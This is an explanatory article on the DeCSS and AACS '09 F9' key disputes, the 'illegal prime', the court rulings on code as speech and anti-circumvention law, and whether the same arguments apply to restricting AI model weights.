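# DeCSS, the AACS key and whether AI model weights can be suppressed

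## What was DeCSS, and how did it survive the lawsuits?

An illegal number is a number that encodes information that is illegal to publish, or that someone claims is illegal. Anyone can read any digital file as a single whole number, because a file is a row of bytes and each byte is a number from 0 to 255. The text "Hi", for instance, is the byte 72 followed by the byte 105. Read as two digits in base 256, the way 4 and 7 make 47 in base 10, these bytes make the number 72 × 256 + 105 = 18,537. The same conversion works for a poem, a film or a program, and longer files make longer numbers.

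Any computer file can be read as one number, and two fights over disc encryption turned this fact into a political argument. From 1999 the Hollywood studios tried to get DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs, off the internet. In 2007 the body that licenses the encryption on high-definition discs tried to do the same with a 16-byte key. Both spread further as a result, and people who say "you can't ban numbers" now say it about artificial intelligence too. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model when run with suitable software. They are stored in files, so a set of weights is also one number, with billions of digits or more.

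### How CSS locked a DVD

The studios were nervous about digital discs because a copy of a digital film is as good as the original. They put their films on DVD only after the electronics companies Matsushita and Toshiba offered them an encryption scheme, the Content Scramble System (CSS), in 1996. CSS allowed only licensed players to play the discs.

CSS encrypts a film in layers, as the Oslo first instance court explained when it tried one of the makers of DeCSS (*Jon Johansen Court Decision*, 2003). A title key scrambles the film, a disc key scrambles the title key, and about 400 player keys each scramble a separate copy of the disc key. All of those copies are stored on the disc. A licensed player holds at least one player key, which it uses to recover the disc key, then the title key, then the film. Before this, the drive and the player complete a handshake, so that the drive sends the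 disc's contents only to a recognised player.

Because there were so many player keys, the studios could revoke a leaked one by leaving its copy of the disc key off future discs. The leaked key could not open those discs, but other manufacturers' players would still play them.

Each key had only 40 bits, which allows 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possibilities. A fast home computer of 1999 could try them all within a day. The Borgarting Appellate Court noted in *The Norwegian DVD case* (2003) that US export law ruled out longer keys. The cipher was also flawed. At the end of 1999, a programmer called Frank Stevenson found that it gave only about 16 bits of real protection, or 65,536 possibilities, and he wrote a program that broke it in less than a second.

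A licence to build a DVD player cost only a million yen, then about $9,200, for each category of product. But licensees had to keep the player keys secret, and this shut out Linux, the free operating system whose programmers publish their source code (the human-readable text of a program) for anyone to inspect and change. A key in public source code would not be secret. In the autumn of 1999 Linux had no licensed DVD player, so Linux users who had bought a DVD could not watch it on their own computers. By the summer of 2000 two companies held licences and were planning Linux players.

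### What the anti-circumvention rule forbids

The studios also had legal protection under section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, the anti-circumvention rule, which contains two bans. The first prohibits breaking a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The second prohibits offering the public a technology that meets any one of three conditions: its main purpose is to break such a measure, it has little other commercial use, or the supplier markets it for that purpose.

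A person can violate the ban on tools by posting a decryption program even if nobody copies a film, the poster has never decrypted a disc, and everyone who downloads the program owns the discs they use it on. The people who posted DeCSS argued that a 40-bit cipher was too weak to "effectively" control access, as the statute requires. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected this argument in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*, holding that a measure is effective if, in ordinary use, a person needs the key to gain access. Under the defendants' reading, the law would protect only measures that nobody could break.

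### From a chat room to the courts

DeCSS was assembled over a few weeks in September 1999. A German programmer known only as "the nomad" reverse-engineered a licensed Windows player made by Xing, which had left its player key almost unprotected, and worked out the decryption algorithm. Derek Fawcus, who was working on DVD software for Linux, had written code for the handshake. Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, combined the two and added a graphical interface so that people who could not program could use it. He tested it on 200 megabytes of *The Matrix* and published it on 6 October 1999.

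He also uploaded the source code by mistake and took it down the same day. The source contained the Xing key, and Johansen was afraid that the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), which issued the CSS licences, would revoke it, which would have stopped DeCSS from working on new discs. But a programmer called Brian Demsky had already downloaded the program and was using its algorithm to search for the other player keys. By 9 October he had found about 400 of them. Someone reposted the source code anonymously on 25 October, and Stevenson used it to write his own program, which needed no player key at all. Revocation was then no longer a workable remedy. The studios would have had to revoke every key, which would have stopped every licensed player already sold from playing future discs, and even this would not have stopped Stevenson's method.

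In the last months of 1999 the studios sent cease-and-desist letters to websites that carried DeCSS. Some took it down, but hundreds of others had it by the end of the year, including the site of *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, a magazine run by Eric Corley. He had posted the program in November with an article about how it was created, and he later explained that a journalist has to show the evidence. He told the court that writing about DeCSS without the code would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture, a remark the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit recorded in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001).

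Eight studios sued Corley and two other men in New York in January 2000, under the ban on circumvention tools. On 20 January Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered DeCSS off Corley's site until the trial. Corley complied, but he kept up his existing list of links to other people's copies, in what he called "electronic civil disobedience". His site urged readers all over the world to mirror the files, and by July the list had grown to nearly five hundred links.

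Kaplan ruled for the studios in August 2000. The studios admitted they had no direct evidence of anyone using DeCSS on a particular film and then sending that film over the internet, but Kaplan gave this little weight. The studios' expert had gone into a chat room and, with little effort, swapped a decrypted *Sleepless in Seattle* for a decrypted *The Matrix*, which took about six hours. Kaplan also thought that publishing DeCSS was itself the harm. He compared it to printing a bank vault's combination in a national newspaper, which would force the bank to change the lock even if no thief ever used the combination. He accepted that code is partly speech, but held that the government may still regulate what it does. His final order barred Corley from posting DeCSS and from knowingly linking to it, and the appeals court upheld the order in November 2001.

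The studios won their case, but the order kept the program off only one website. Copies remained on hundreds of others, many of which had gone up because of the lawsuit. Kaplan had expected this, and wrote that the defendants obviously hoped to make effective relief "difficult or impossible".

In California the DVD CCA argued instead that the workings of CSS were a trade secret, and it sued Andrew Bunner and many other people who had put DeCSS online. A judge granted a preliminary injunction in January 2000. The association dropped the suit four years later, and in February 2004 a state appeals court threw out the injunction, largely because so many people had published the secret by then.

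### The two acquittals of Jon Johansen

Johansen faced a criminal trial. In January 2000, the studios' trade association and the DVD CCA complained to Økokrim, the Norwegian authority that investigates and prosecutes economic crime. Økokrim indicted him in May 2002 under section 145 of the penal code. The section originally banned opening other people's letters, and by 1999 it also banned breaking a protection to gain unauthorised access to data. The prosecutors asked for a 90-day suspended sentence.

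The Oslo first instance court acquitted Johansen on 7 January 2003, and most of its reasoning concerned the word "unauthorised". The judges held that, under the section, access is unauthorised if a person has no right to the data, and that it does not matter if he gets at the data in a way the producer did not intend. Someone who buys a legally made DVD has a right to watch the film, and Johansen had bought his two films, *The Matrix* and *The Fifth Element*, in ordinary shops. The player keys did not change this, because nobody had shown that Xing protected its key, so "the nomad" had broken no protection in reading it, and Demsky's guessing had given nobody access to a film they had no right to see.

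The remaining charge was that Johansen had helped others commit the offence. The court treated DeCSS like any other product with both lawful and unlawful uses, and the maker of such a product is not normally an accomplice of those who misuse it. Økokrim's own investigator knew of no case of anyone using DeCSS on a pirated disc.

Johansen said he had wanted to help build a Linux player. But DeCSS ran on Windows, he had no Linux on his computers as late as 26 October 1999, and he had told someone in a chat that they would soon be copying DVDs, once the price of burners fell. The judges did not really accept his explanation, but they acquitted him because the prosecution had not proved beyond reasonable doubt that his purpose was piracy.

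Økokrim appealed, and on 22 December 2003 the Borgarting Appellate Court unanimously acquitted him again, on more favourable grounds. It believed his account about Linux, and accepted that he had written DeCSS for Windows because Linux could not yet read the file format on DVDs. It also held that making the copy was itself lawful, reasoning that Norwegian copyright law allowed copies for private use, that discs are easier to damage than books, and that small print on the cover could not remove the buyer's right to copy. The court found piracy barely practical in 1999, when sending an uncompressed film over an ISDN line would have taken about 12 days and a DVD burner cost about 20,000 kroner. The IPKat (2004), a blog on intellectual property law, reported that Økokrim let the deadline for a further appeal pass.

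Kaplan and the Norwegian judges reached different outcomes on the same program mostly because the statutes differed. American law banned supplying the tool, so Kaplan could treat the Linux motive as irrelevant. Under the Norwegian section, the question was who had a right to the data. Neither Norwegian court held that the law cannot reach code or numbers. Norway tightened its legislation after Johansen's acts, and the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law, was unsure whether a court would have decided the case the same way under the newer rules.

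### Protest copies

During the lawsuits, programmers copied DeCSS into forms that looked less and less like a program. The code's small size made this easier. The shortest versions were well under 600 keystrokes, according to *illegal prime*, an entry on PrimePages, a website that keeps records of large prime numbers.

A company called Copyleft printed the source code on T-shirts. The point of the joke was that if the code was a forbidden device, so was a shirt with the code on it. Vice's *Can a Number Be Illegal?* and PrimePages both say the studios' association named the shirt makers in a lawsuit. The New York judgment doesn't list them as defendants, so they were probably sued in the California case.

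Seth Schoen, a programmer, wrote the decryption method as a long poem in haiku stanzas. A competent reader could rebuild the program from the poem, yet poetry is one of the clearest cases of protected speech. Anyone who wanted to ban DeCSS but not poetry would have to explain why the two should be treated differently.

David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the same challenge more systematically. His online "Gallery of CSS Descramblers" collected versions of the algorithm, from code that a computer could run to descriptions meant for people. He asked where along that range a court could draw a line. Touretzky testified at the New York trial, and the gallery became an exhibit. Kaplan partly agreed with him. He found that people can read all code, that source code is easier to read than the object code a machine runs, and that the boundary between them is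 blurred. He still banned both, because either one would end up decrypting DVDs.

Some protesters wrote a harmless program that strips style sheets (also abbreviated CSS) out of web pages, and named it DeCSS as a decoy for the studios' searches. At least one school mistook it for the real DeCSS and removed a student's page.

### The illegal prime

One of these copies was a prime number, a whole number divisible only by 1 and itself. In *Illegal Prime Number?*, Phil Carmody (2001) explained that he wanted to store the code somewhere "beyond the reach of the law", in a form that people would have a reason to publish regardless of what it encoded. He already searched for large primes and knew that PrimePages archives them for their own sake, so he set out to turn DeCSS into a prime in four steps.

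1. Compress the source code with gzip, a standard program for making files smaller.
2. Read the compressed file as one number, and call it *k*.
3. Add bytes to the end of the file. Gzip stops where the compressed data stop and ignores whatever follows, so the longer file still unpacks to the same source code. In arithmetic, adding one byte means multiplying *k* by 256 and adding a number from 0 to 255.
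4. Try one ending after another until the whole number is prime.

The search is short because primes are common, even among very large numbers. Around a number *N*, roughly one whole number in ln *N* (the natural logarithm of *N*) is prime. Carmody's number has 1,401 digits, so ln *N* is about 1,401 × 2.3026, or 3,226, and about one number in 3,200 of that size is prime. Even numbers this large cannot be prime, and skipping them brings the odds to one in 1,600, the figure Carmody gives.

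He first tried adding a single byte, but none of the 128 possible odd endings gave a prime. The chance that one would was only about 8 percent. Two bytes allow 32,768 odd endings, about 20 of which should give primes, and 2,083 worked. The first prime is *k* × 256² + 2,083. His software threw out candidates with small factors and tested each of the rest in a few seconds, so finding a probable prime would have taken an hour or two at most. Proving that it was prime required a slower method.

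The same trick would not work for model weights, because a 10-gigabyte file makes a number of about 24 billion digits, which is far too long to test for primality.

The famous 1,401-digit prime was too small for the archive. PrimePages kept a list of the 20 largest primes proved by a general method based on elliptic curves, which works on numbers with no special form, and Carmody aimed for that list. He padded the file with a long run of zero bytes and arrived at *k* × 256²¹¹ + 99, which has 1,905 digits. It was then the tenth-largest prime proved by this method. Both digit counts are consistent with a compressed file of 580 bytes, with 2 bytes added for the smaller prime and 211 for the larger.

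Carmody needed a prime because the longer number could then qualify for the list of record primes by size alone. Deleting it would make the list mathematically wrong, whereas deleting an ordinary copy of DeCSS from a website would remove only that copy. But Carmody did not insist that the numbers stay up. He thanked Chris Caldwell, who ran PrimePages, for taking the risk, and told him to replace them with a placeholder if there was trouble.

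The prime contains only the DeCSS source code, which *48565...29443 (1401-digits)* (Caldwell, 2001) describes as "sans tables". Anyone who unpacks it still has to supply the algorithm's lookup tables and compile the program. PrimePages points out that infinitely many primes unpack to the same code, and the same search would turn any other short file, including a computer virus, into a prime. Carmody wrote that pretty much anyone could have done what he did.

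Out-Law, a legal news service run by the law firm Pinsent Masons, still saw a puzzle for the courts. The New York order covered any "computer program, file or device" that could decrypt DVDs, and it was not obvious that a number was any of these. Carmody's next prime made it harder to deny that a number could be a program. A programmer called Charles Hannum had written a very short version of DeCSS, and Carmody altered it until the compiled program was itself a prime, of 1,811 digits. Carmody and Caldwell (2001), in *49310...43537 (1811-digits)*, date the proof to 10 September 2001. Unlike his earlier prime, this one runs as a program when written out as bytes, without being unpacked or compiled.

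## Why did the AACS key spread, and what did the law still achieve?

After CSS was broken, the companies planning the next generation of discs expected keys to leak again. Their new encryption scheme, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), protects HD DVD and Blu-ray discs. The backers of its licensing body, AACS LA, included Disney, Warner Brothers, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Sony. Healey (2007) pointed out in *AACS Diggs a hole* that AACS LA could put new locks on future discs after each breach, a remedy the studios had lacked against DeCSS.

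### How AACS shuts out a player

Under CSS, many players shared each key, so the studios could not revoke one player without revoking the others that used its key. AACS has room for 2³¹ separate players, or about 2.1 billion. The cryptographer Hal Finney explained the scheme in a post published by Financial Cryptography as *Hal Finney on 'AACS and Processing Key'* (2007). He believed that each hardware player had its own set of keys, while all copies of a software player shared one set because software is easy to update.

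A disc cannot carry a separately encrypted key for each of 2.1 billion players. At 16 bytes each, the keys would fill 34 gigabytes, more than a single-layer Blu-ray disc holds. AACS avoids this problem with a method that Dalit Naor, Moni Naor and Jeff Lotspiech published in 2001. The method places each player at its own tip of a tree that splits in two at every level. Every position in the tree has a key. A player stores a small set of device keys, from which it can calculate the key for any position except those on the path from its own tip to the root.

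In a tree with eight players, AACS LA can shut out player 3 by encrypting the disc with the key that belongs to player 3's tip, which the other seven players can calculate but player 3 cannot. To shut out players 3 and 6, AACS LA puts two encrypted copies on the disc, one for players 1 to 4 except 3, and one for players 5 to 8 except 6. Each half of the tree has its own set of keys, so player 6 cannot open the copy meant for the first half.

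These copies sit in a key block on the disc, and the keys that open them are called processing keys. A speaker from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, said at a Chaos Computer Club congress in December 2007 that revoking *r* players takes at most 2*r* − 1 copies, and about 1.25*r* on average. The key block therefore grows with the number of revoked players, regardless of how many are sold.

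The method always has to exclude at least one player, but no players had been revoked when the first discs came out in 2006. AACS LA therefore left one tip of the tree empty and treated it as revoked. It then encrypted every disc with the processing key for "everyone except the empty tip". Every player could calculate this key, so anyone who extracted it from one player could use it on all the discs issued until then. CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, called this a "strange quirk" in the choice of keys.

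The key was useless without the disc's Volume ID, a number specific to each title that is hard to get from a drive. Hackers got Volume IDs by eavesdropping on the cable between drive and computer or by altering the drive's firmware. Finney thought this was still too hard for typical users.

### From a forum to the front page of Digg

On 26 December 2006, someone using the name muslix64 published BackupHDDVD, a program that could decrypt HD DVDs, on Doom9, a forum about video conversion. It came without keys, but muslix64 reported finding title keys in the computer's memory while a software player was showing a film. Each title key decrypted only one film, so someone had to obtain each disc, extract its key and post it. By mid-January, a decrypted copy of *Serenity* was on a file-sharing network. On 11 February 2007, a Doom9 member called arnezami posted the processing key beginning "09 F9",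 having also found it by watching a player's memory.

On 17 April Proskauer Rose, the law firm that had represented the studios against Corley, began sending letters on behalf of AACS LA that told websites to remove the key and any links to it. AACS LA had announced the day before that it was revoking the compromised software players, so Healey asked why it wanted a public fight over a key that would soon be obsolete. Michael Ayers, who chaired the AACS business group, told him the group wanted to limit copying until the revocation took effect and to show that it would not stand by while people attacked AACS.

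For two weeks hardly anyone noticed the takedown letters, according to *In Web Uproar, DVD Antipiracy Code Spreads Wildly* (2007), a New York Times report reprinted in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. Most websites complied, and so did Cory Doctorow, a writer at the blog Boing Boing, who had posted the key on a blog for a class he taught. He then linked to a 30 April post titled "Spread this number", according to Search Engine Land's *Digg Gives In To User Revolt*.

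The post became popular on Digg, a news site whose users voted stories onto the front page. Digg had 25 employees and about 16 million readers a month. It removed the story on its lawyers' advice. A user called CJ Millisock submitted a copy, which collected 15,492 votes before Digg deleted it and closed his account.

On 1 May Digg's users flooded the site with the key. At 1 p.m. Pacific time chief executive Jay Adelson asked them to help protect the company from lawsuits that could shut it down, according to The Register's *Digg buried by users in piracy face-down*. Submissions arrived faster than staff could delete them, and for a while every front-page story was about the key. At about 9 p.m. Digg went against its lawyers' advice, and founder Kevin Rose announced that the site would stop deleting the key, which he included in the announcement's title. Princeton CITP's *Digg Users Revolt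 Over AACS Key* suggested that Digg was thinking more about market share than free speech.

The AACS key is only sixteen bytes long, so people could put it almost anywhere. The musician Keith Burgon sang it to a guitar on YouTube. The writer John Marcotte encoded it in a flag. A web colour takes three bytes, so five stripes held the first fifteen, and he printed the last byte, C0, in the corner. A programmer split the key into two marker values in the Linux kernel's source code, where it stayed until 2024.

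### Did the letters cause the spread?

This kind of backfire, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it, was already called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, who had sued over a photograph of her house. The usual evidence that it happened here is the number of pages Google found with the key. *Impact*, a Stanford student project, reports a rise from 9,410 pages to more than 700,000 within a week. The first count dates from the afternoon of 1 May, and the BBC reported almost 700,000 on 4 May, in an article quoted in Boing Boing's *AACS vows to fight people who publish the key* (2007). EDUCAUSE Review reported well over 1.5 million by the summer, though that count was for "09 F9" and not the whole key.

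These page counts are rough. On 2 May, Writers Write's *HD-DVD Processing Code Spreads Despite Attempts to Stop It* (2007) put Google's count at 57,200, up from 32,000 earlier in the day, while another report gave nearly 300,000 that morning. The counts also don't measure how many people decrypted a disc.

A bigger problem is that there is no count from before 17 April. By the time anyone counted, the letters had been going out for two weeks. The only evidence for the earlier period is an impression in Princeton CITP's *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key* that the key had been on "a few websites for months". The counts therefore can't isolate the effect of the letters.

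The timing and the protesters' accounts are better evidence. The key had been public for eleven weeks without much interest, and then the number of pages containing it grew more than seventyfold in three days, beginning on the day Digg explained its deletions. Burgon said the key had become famous because AACS LA tried to keep it quiet. The attempt at suppression seems to have caused most of the spread. The letters mostly worked while they went to small sites, and backfired only once a popular website had acted on them in front of its users.

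### Was it illegal to publish the key?

In its letters, AACS LA accused websites of offering a "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof" for getting round AACS, which is the wording of the anti-circumvention rule's ban on tools. It did not claim to own the number. EFF, which had defended Corley, wrote in a legal primer that AACS LA would probably argue that the key is a component of a decryption program, that somebody extracted it to break AACS, and that it has no other commercial use. AACS LA could also cite the New York judgment on DeCSS.

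Search Engine Land doubted that publishing a number, or even full instructions, could count as supplying a device. Unlike DeCSS, which was a working program, the key did nothing without software and a Volume ID. AACS LA had also created the key for licensed players, which makes it harder to argue that it was "primarily designed or produced" for circumvention. But the statute expressly covers parts. Chris Sprigman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, told the New York Times that spreading even part of a circumvention technique was illegal. *AACS vows to fight bloggers over number*, a post on the legal blog TechnoLlama, likewise described the key as a very important element of a circumvention device.

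Websites that hosted other people's posts also worried that removing the key might not protect them. American law normally protects a host from copyright claims if it removes infringing material when asked, but several courts had suggested that supplying a circumvention tool is a separate offence from copyright infringement. EFF noted that a court could award between $200 and $2,500 for each "offer" of a tool. If a judge had counted a thousand posts on Digg as separate offers, the company would have owed between $200,000 and $2.5 million.

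No court decided the question, because AACS LA is not known to have sued anyone for publishing the key, and prosecutors brought no charges. Ayers had told the BBC that AACS LA would take "whatever action is appropriate", but admitted that tracking down everyone who had posted the key would take a lot of resources. Richard Neff, an intellectual property lawyer quoted in *Studios Face Tough Battle Protecting Hi-Def DVDs* (2007), called publishing the key a violation "without a satisfying remedy", since nobody could sue every blogger. He thought AACS LA would do better to change the key.

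### How long did the new key last?

AACS LA was already replacing the compromised keys. The makers of the two compromised software players, WinDVD and PowerDVD, gave their customers updates with new device keys. New discs then carried a key block that excluded the old versions and required different processing keys, so the "09 F9" key could not open them. It still opened all earlier discs, because AACS LA could not change discs people had already bought.

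The change was slow because player manufacturers' licences entitled them to 90 days' notice before AACS LA revoked their keys. The first new discs were therefore due in shops on 22 May, about three months after the first player's device keys had leaked. On 17 May SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold a copying program called AnyDVD, released an update that could already decrypt them. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), SlySoft had apparently extracted another player's keys and kept this secret until AACS LA had revoked the publicly known ones. AACS LA could work out which player it was, but would then have to give another 90 days' notice, and SlySoft could hold further keys in reserve.

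On 23 May, the day after the release date, an anonymous reader posted the new processing key in a comment on a blog run by Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist. There was no revolt like the one over the earlier key, and Arnezami confirmed a week later that the new key worked.

In December the EFF speaker at the Chaos Computer Club congress reported that SlySoft was breaking key blocks faster than AACS LA issued them. In August 2008 a new block was broken on the day it came out. People who relied on free tools sometimes had to wait much longer, and the processing keys for two blocks from autumn 2008 did not become public until March 2009. Revocation never stopped copying, but it forced people who wanted to copy new discs to keep getting new keys, and for months at a time the reliable supplier was a company that charged for them. Stevenson's attack on CSS kept working without such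 updates, and so do published model weights, which nobody can revoke.

### What the studios kept out of the shops

DeCSS and the "09 F9" key are still online, but the studios also used the anti-circumvention rule against products, and they mostly won those cases.

321 Studios sold DVD X Copy, a Windows program for duplicating DVDs, through major retailers. It expected a lawsuit, so in April 2002 it sued the film studios first, arguing that the anti-circumvention rule violated its customers' right to make fair use of films they had bought. The film studios countersued. In February 2004 Judge Susan Illston, in the federal court in San Francisco, ruled for the film studios and gave the company seven days to stop selling the product in the United States. Under her ruling, it did not matter that a customer might have a lawful use for the copy. 321 Studios withdrew its products from American shops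 and closed in August.

A programmer known as Lightning UK! developed DVD Decrypter, a free program, without a company behind him. In June 2005 he received a cease-and-desist letter from Macrovision, a copy-protection company, and decided it was in his interest to comply. A mirror site was offering the last version within a day or so, but development stopped. Later that year AfterDawn, a Finnish download site, also removed the program after a letter from Macrovision. Lightning UK! reused the disc-burning part in a new program, ImgBurn, but left out the decryption for legal reasons.

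RealNetworks had a stronger position than either, because it held a CSS licence. Its program RealDVD, which went on sale in September 2008, saved a DVD to a computer's hard drive and kept the copy encrypted so the buyer could not easily share it. The studios and the DVD CCA went to court, and sales stopped within days. In *RealNetworks, Inc. v. DVD Copy Control Association* (2009), Judge Marilyn Hall Patel issued a preliminary injunction. She accepted that storing a backup of one's own DVD might well be fair use, but held that federal law still banned selling the tool that made it. RealNetworks settled in March 2010, paid $4.5 million towards the studios' legal costs and agreed not to sell RealDVD again.

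DeCSS had been public for almost nine years when RealDVD went on sale. People could already copy DVDs with free programs they found online, and the injunction against RealNetworks did not affect those programs. It is easier for a claimant to keep a file out of lawful products than to remove it from the internet, which requires finding every copy and someone to sue for each. Companies that make lawful products have offices, retailers and money to lose, and most of them obey a court order or never launch the product.

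This was worth money to the studios. In 2007 they were working on "managed copy", a feature that would let buyers make a limited number of copies of a high-definition disc. Healey reported that studio executives thought copyable discs should cost more than others. A copying program sold legally in shops would have undercut that price. The EFF speaker similarly predicted that AACS would not stop large-scale piracy, but called it "a powerful platform control tool". People who used free software would have no lawful way to play the discs they bought, and the speaker expected many to turn to pirated copies.

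## Is "you can't ban numbers" right in law?

People who say "you can't ban numbers" usually mean that banning a number is absurd, that code is speech and therefore protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and that nobody can recall a file once copies are out. The last claim, about enforcement, largely held for DeCSS and the "09 F9" key. The protesters did much worse on the first two, which concern what lawmakers and courts may do.

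### Who says it about model weights

Some writers on AI make the DVD protesters' argument about mathematics instead of numbers. It appears in the titles of Jeremy Howard's "Politicians can't change math" (2024) and a 2026 essay, "You cannot ban math, software, or physics".

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argued that weights are mostly not speech. Alec Muffett, a security engineer, reposted the title on his blog with the word "Poppycock" and predicted that people would print model weights on T-shirts by 2026, as they had done with DeCSS. But the shortest versions of DeCSS took fewer than 600 keystrokes, whereas a small language model has about a billion weights. At four digits per weight and 10,000 characters per shirt, it would fill 400,000 shirts.

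Muffett did not mention DeCSS. In another essay, *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, he compared weights with cryptography, pirated music and films, and the source code of the Unix operating system. He argued there that control fails in practice, not that the law forbids it.

EFF made the legal argument in June 2026, after the Trump administration had imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. It wrote that code is still speech and that restricting AI models raises the same concerns as restricting encryption did in the 1990s. It did not cite the DeCSS case, in which it had defended the losing side. The models were closed and ran on Anthropic's own servers, so EFF was not writing about published weights. It also accepted that the security risks might eventually justify limited regulation.

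Others have applied the argument directly to open models. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), sent to a US government agency studying open weights, argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict their publication. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the protection of code as speech a real constitutional barrier. Barthold's *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) defended the output of AI systems rather than their weights. A court could accept that a chatbot's answers are speech without deciding whether weights are, since most people who read those answers never hold the weights.

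Rozenshtein cites the DeCSS judgment against the claim that "you can't ban numbers". Mark and Scher (2025), who also think that weights are probably unprotected, cite it in *Governing AI R&D*.

### Can a law ban a number?

Courts punish people for distributing images of child abuse, stolen medical records and pirated films, even though every computer file is a number and a number harms nobody by existing. If being a number were a defence, no law could restrict the distribution of anything stored on a computer.

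These laws ban acts, such as offering something to the public. The anti-circumvention rule applies to a person who supplies a file as a way to unlock DVDs. A mathematician who came across the illegal prime while counting, without knowing that it unpacked to a program, would not have supplied anyone with a tool. The prime is puzzling, but it doesn't refute these laws, because Carmody chose it for containing DeCSS and said so.

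The origin of a file can matter as much as its use. Matthew Skala, a computer scientist, called this property "colour" in his 2004 essay "What Colour are your bits?". Two files can be identical bit for bit and still differ in law, because one is a licensed copy and the other is not. A computer cannot detect the difference, so programmers tend to think it isn't real. Lawyers deal with such differences all the time, such as whether a banknote is stolen.

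Liability under trade-secret law depends partly on how the information was obtained. In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California considered a website operator who had posted secrets that he knew, or had reason to know, someone had acquired by improper means. Someone who had worked out the same information independently would not have been liable, even if the file was identical.

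Rewriting something as digits does not change its legal status. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit said in the DeCSS case that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would have the same constitutional protection as one in English. By the same reasoning, an unlawful file is still unlawful when written as a number.

David Touretzky's gallery of descramblers posed a harder problem because it blurred the line between code and description. Judge Kaplan, of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, recorded that Touretzky "readily admitted" that if the two were equivalent, the preliminary order was either too broad or too narrow. The argument could therefore support a wider ban as easily as a narrower one. The studios had asked only for a ban on code, so Kaplan did not have to decide whether to ban descriptions too.

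### How DeCSS could be speech and still be banned

"Code is speech" comes from lawsuits over encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, and US export rules required him to get permission from the State Department. The department refused permission for both the source code and the paper that described it. Bernstein sued and won. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one that his source code was speech, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other much as mathematicians use equations. The majority expressly did not rule on object code.

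The Ninth Circuit withdrew this opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. According to Rozenshtein, the State Department settled before that panel could rule, so *Bernstein* is very influential but has no legal force. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment covers encryption source code. It left the export rule in place and sent the case back to the trial court to weigh what the code could do as well as what it expressed.

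For a publisher, the test a court applies matters more than whether code counts as speech. If the government restricts speech because of its message, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means available. This test is hard to meet. If the government's reason is unrelated to the message, the restriction is "content-neutral" and courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial interest and a restriction that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court developed a version of this easier test in 1968, in a case about a man who had burned his draft card in protest.

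Judge Kaplan did not apply the strict scrutiny Corley needed. He accepted that DeCSS expressed its programmers' ideas, but found that Congress had banned such programs because of what they did. He compared the ban to laws against burglars' tools, which are not meant to restrict expression.

A good objection to this was that a program does nothing until someone runs it, so its publisher is a step removed from any harm. Kaplan answered that once a decryption program is on the internet, the only rational assumption is that people will use it. He compared the spread of DeCSS to that of a contagious disease, because everyone who received a copy could pass on another. Officials can stop an outbreak from a poisoned well by closing the well, but a contagious disease keeps spreading after they find its source. The protesters thought easy copying made a ban pointless, while Kaplan treated it as a reason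 to act against publication, since there would be little anyone could do later.

The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit gave more arguments for treating code as speech. It reasoned that a recipe is speech even though the cook needs an oven, and that programmers learn from reading each other's programs. But a recipe has no effect until a person understands it and acts on it, whereas people can run a program with a click without understanding it. The judges therefore distinguished the information DeCSS conveyed from the instructions it gave a computer, and held that the ban targeted only the instructions. They compared it to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be valid even if some of the keys had slogans on them.

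The judges acknowledged that they saw a choice between impairing some communication and tolerating some unlawful decryption, and they left that choice to Congress. Corley also weakened his argument that the ban went too far by not proposing a narrower restriction that would have stopped the program from spreading instantly around the world.

Links were more difficult, because someone who links to a page may not know everything on it. Kaplan worried that liability would scare people out of linking at all, so he borrowed a test from libel law. A court could ban a link only on clear and convincing evidence that the person behind it knew the unlawful program was there, knew that it was unlawful to offer it, and kept the link in order to spread it. Corley met all three conditions. The appeals court upheld the ban on his links but did not decide whether the test always has to be so strict.

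### Does it matter that everyone already has a copy?

Corley's lawyers also argued that a ban would be futile because DeCSS was already all over the internet. They compared an injunction to locking the barn door after the horse had gone. Kaplan wrote that this possibility had troubled him, but he gave two reasons for granting the injunction anyway.

Wide copying of DeCSS did not protect Corley from an injunction, for two reasons. First, if it were a defence, anyone who expected to be sued would do well to get as many other people as possible to copy the file first, as Corley had urged his readers to do. Second, an injunction concerns the person in court. Someone about to burn a pasture cannot defend himself by pointing to a wildfire heading for it. Corley's site was popular, and every day it offered DeCSS, someone who didn't yet have the program might get it there.

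In California, wide copying defeated the injunction because the DVD CCA had sued under trade-secret law. The First Amendment did not decide the case. The state's supreme court ruled in 2003 that free speech did not automatically prevent a judge from stopping the publication of a trade secret. Stanford CIS (2003), an internet law centre, reported that the judges regarded trade secrets as "purely private information" of too little public importance to raise First Amendment concerns. The judges called their decision "quite limited", since it assumed that the DVD CCA was likely to win its trade-secret claim. Justice Moreno's concurring opinion added that appeals judges must review such injunctions independently, without their usual deference.

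The California Supreme Court sent the case back, and in *DVD Copy Control Assn., Inc. v. Bunner* (2004) the state's Court of Appeal held that the evidence had never justified the injunction. The information had probably stopped being secret by the time the DVD CCA sought the injunction. As *California appellate court rules DeCSS ban unlawful* explains, the secrecy ended because so many people republished the code so quickly that anyone interested could get it, not because of the original posting alone.

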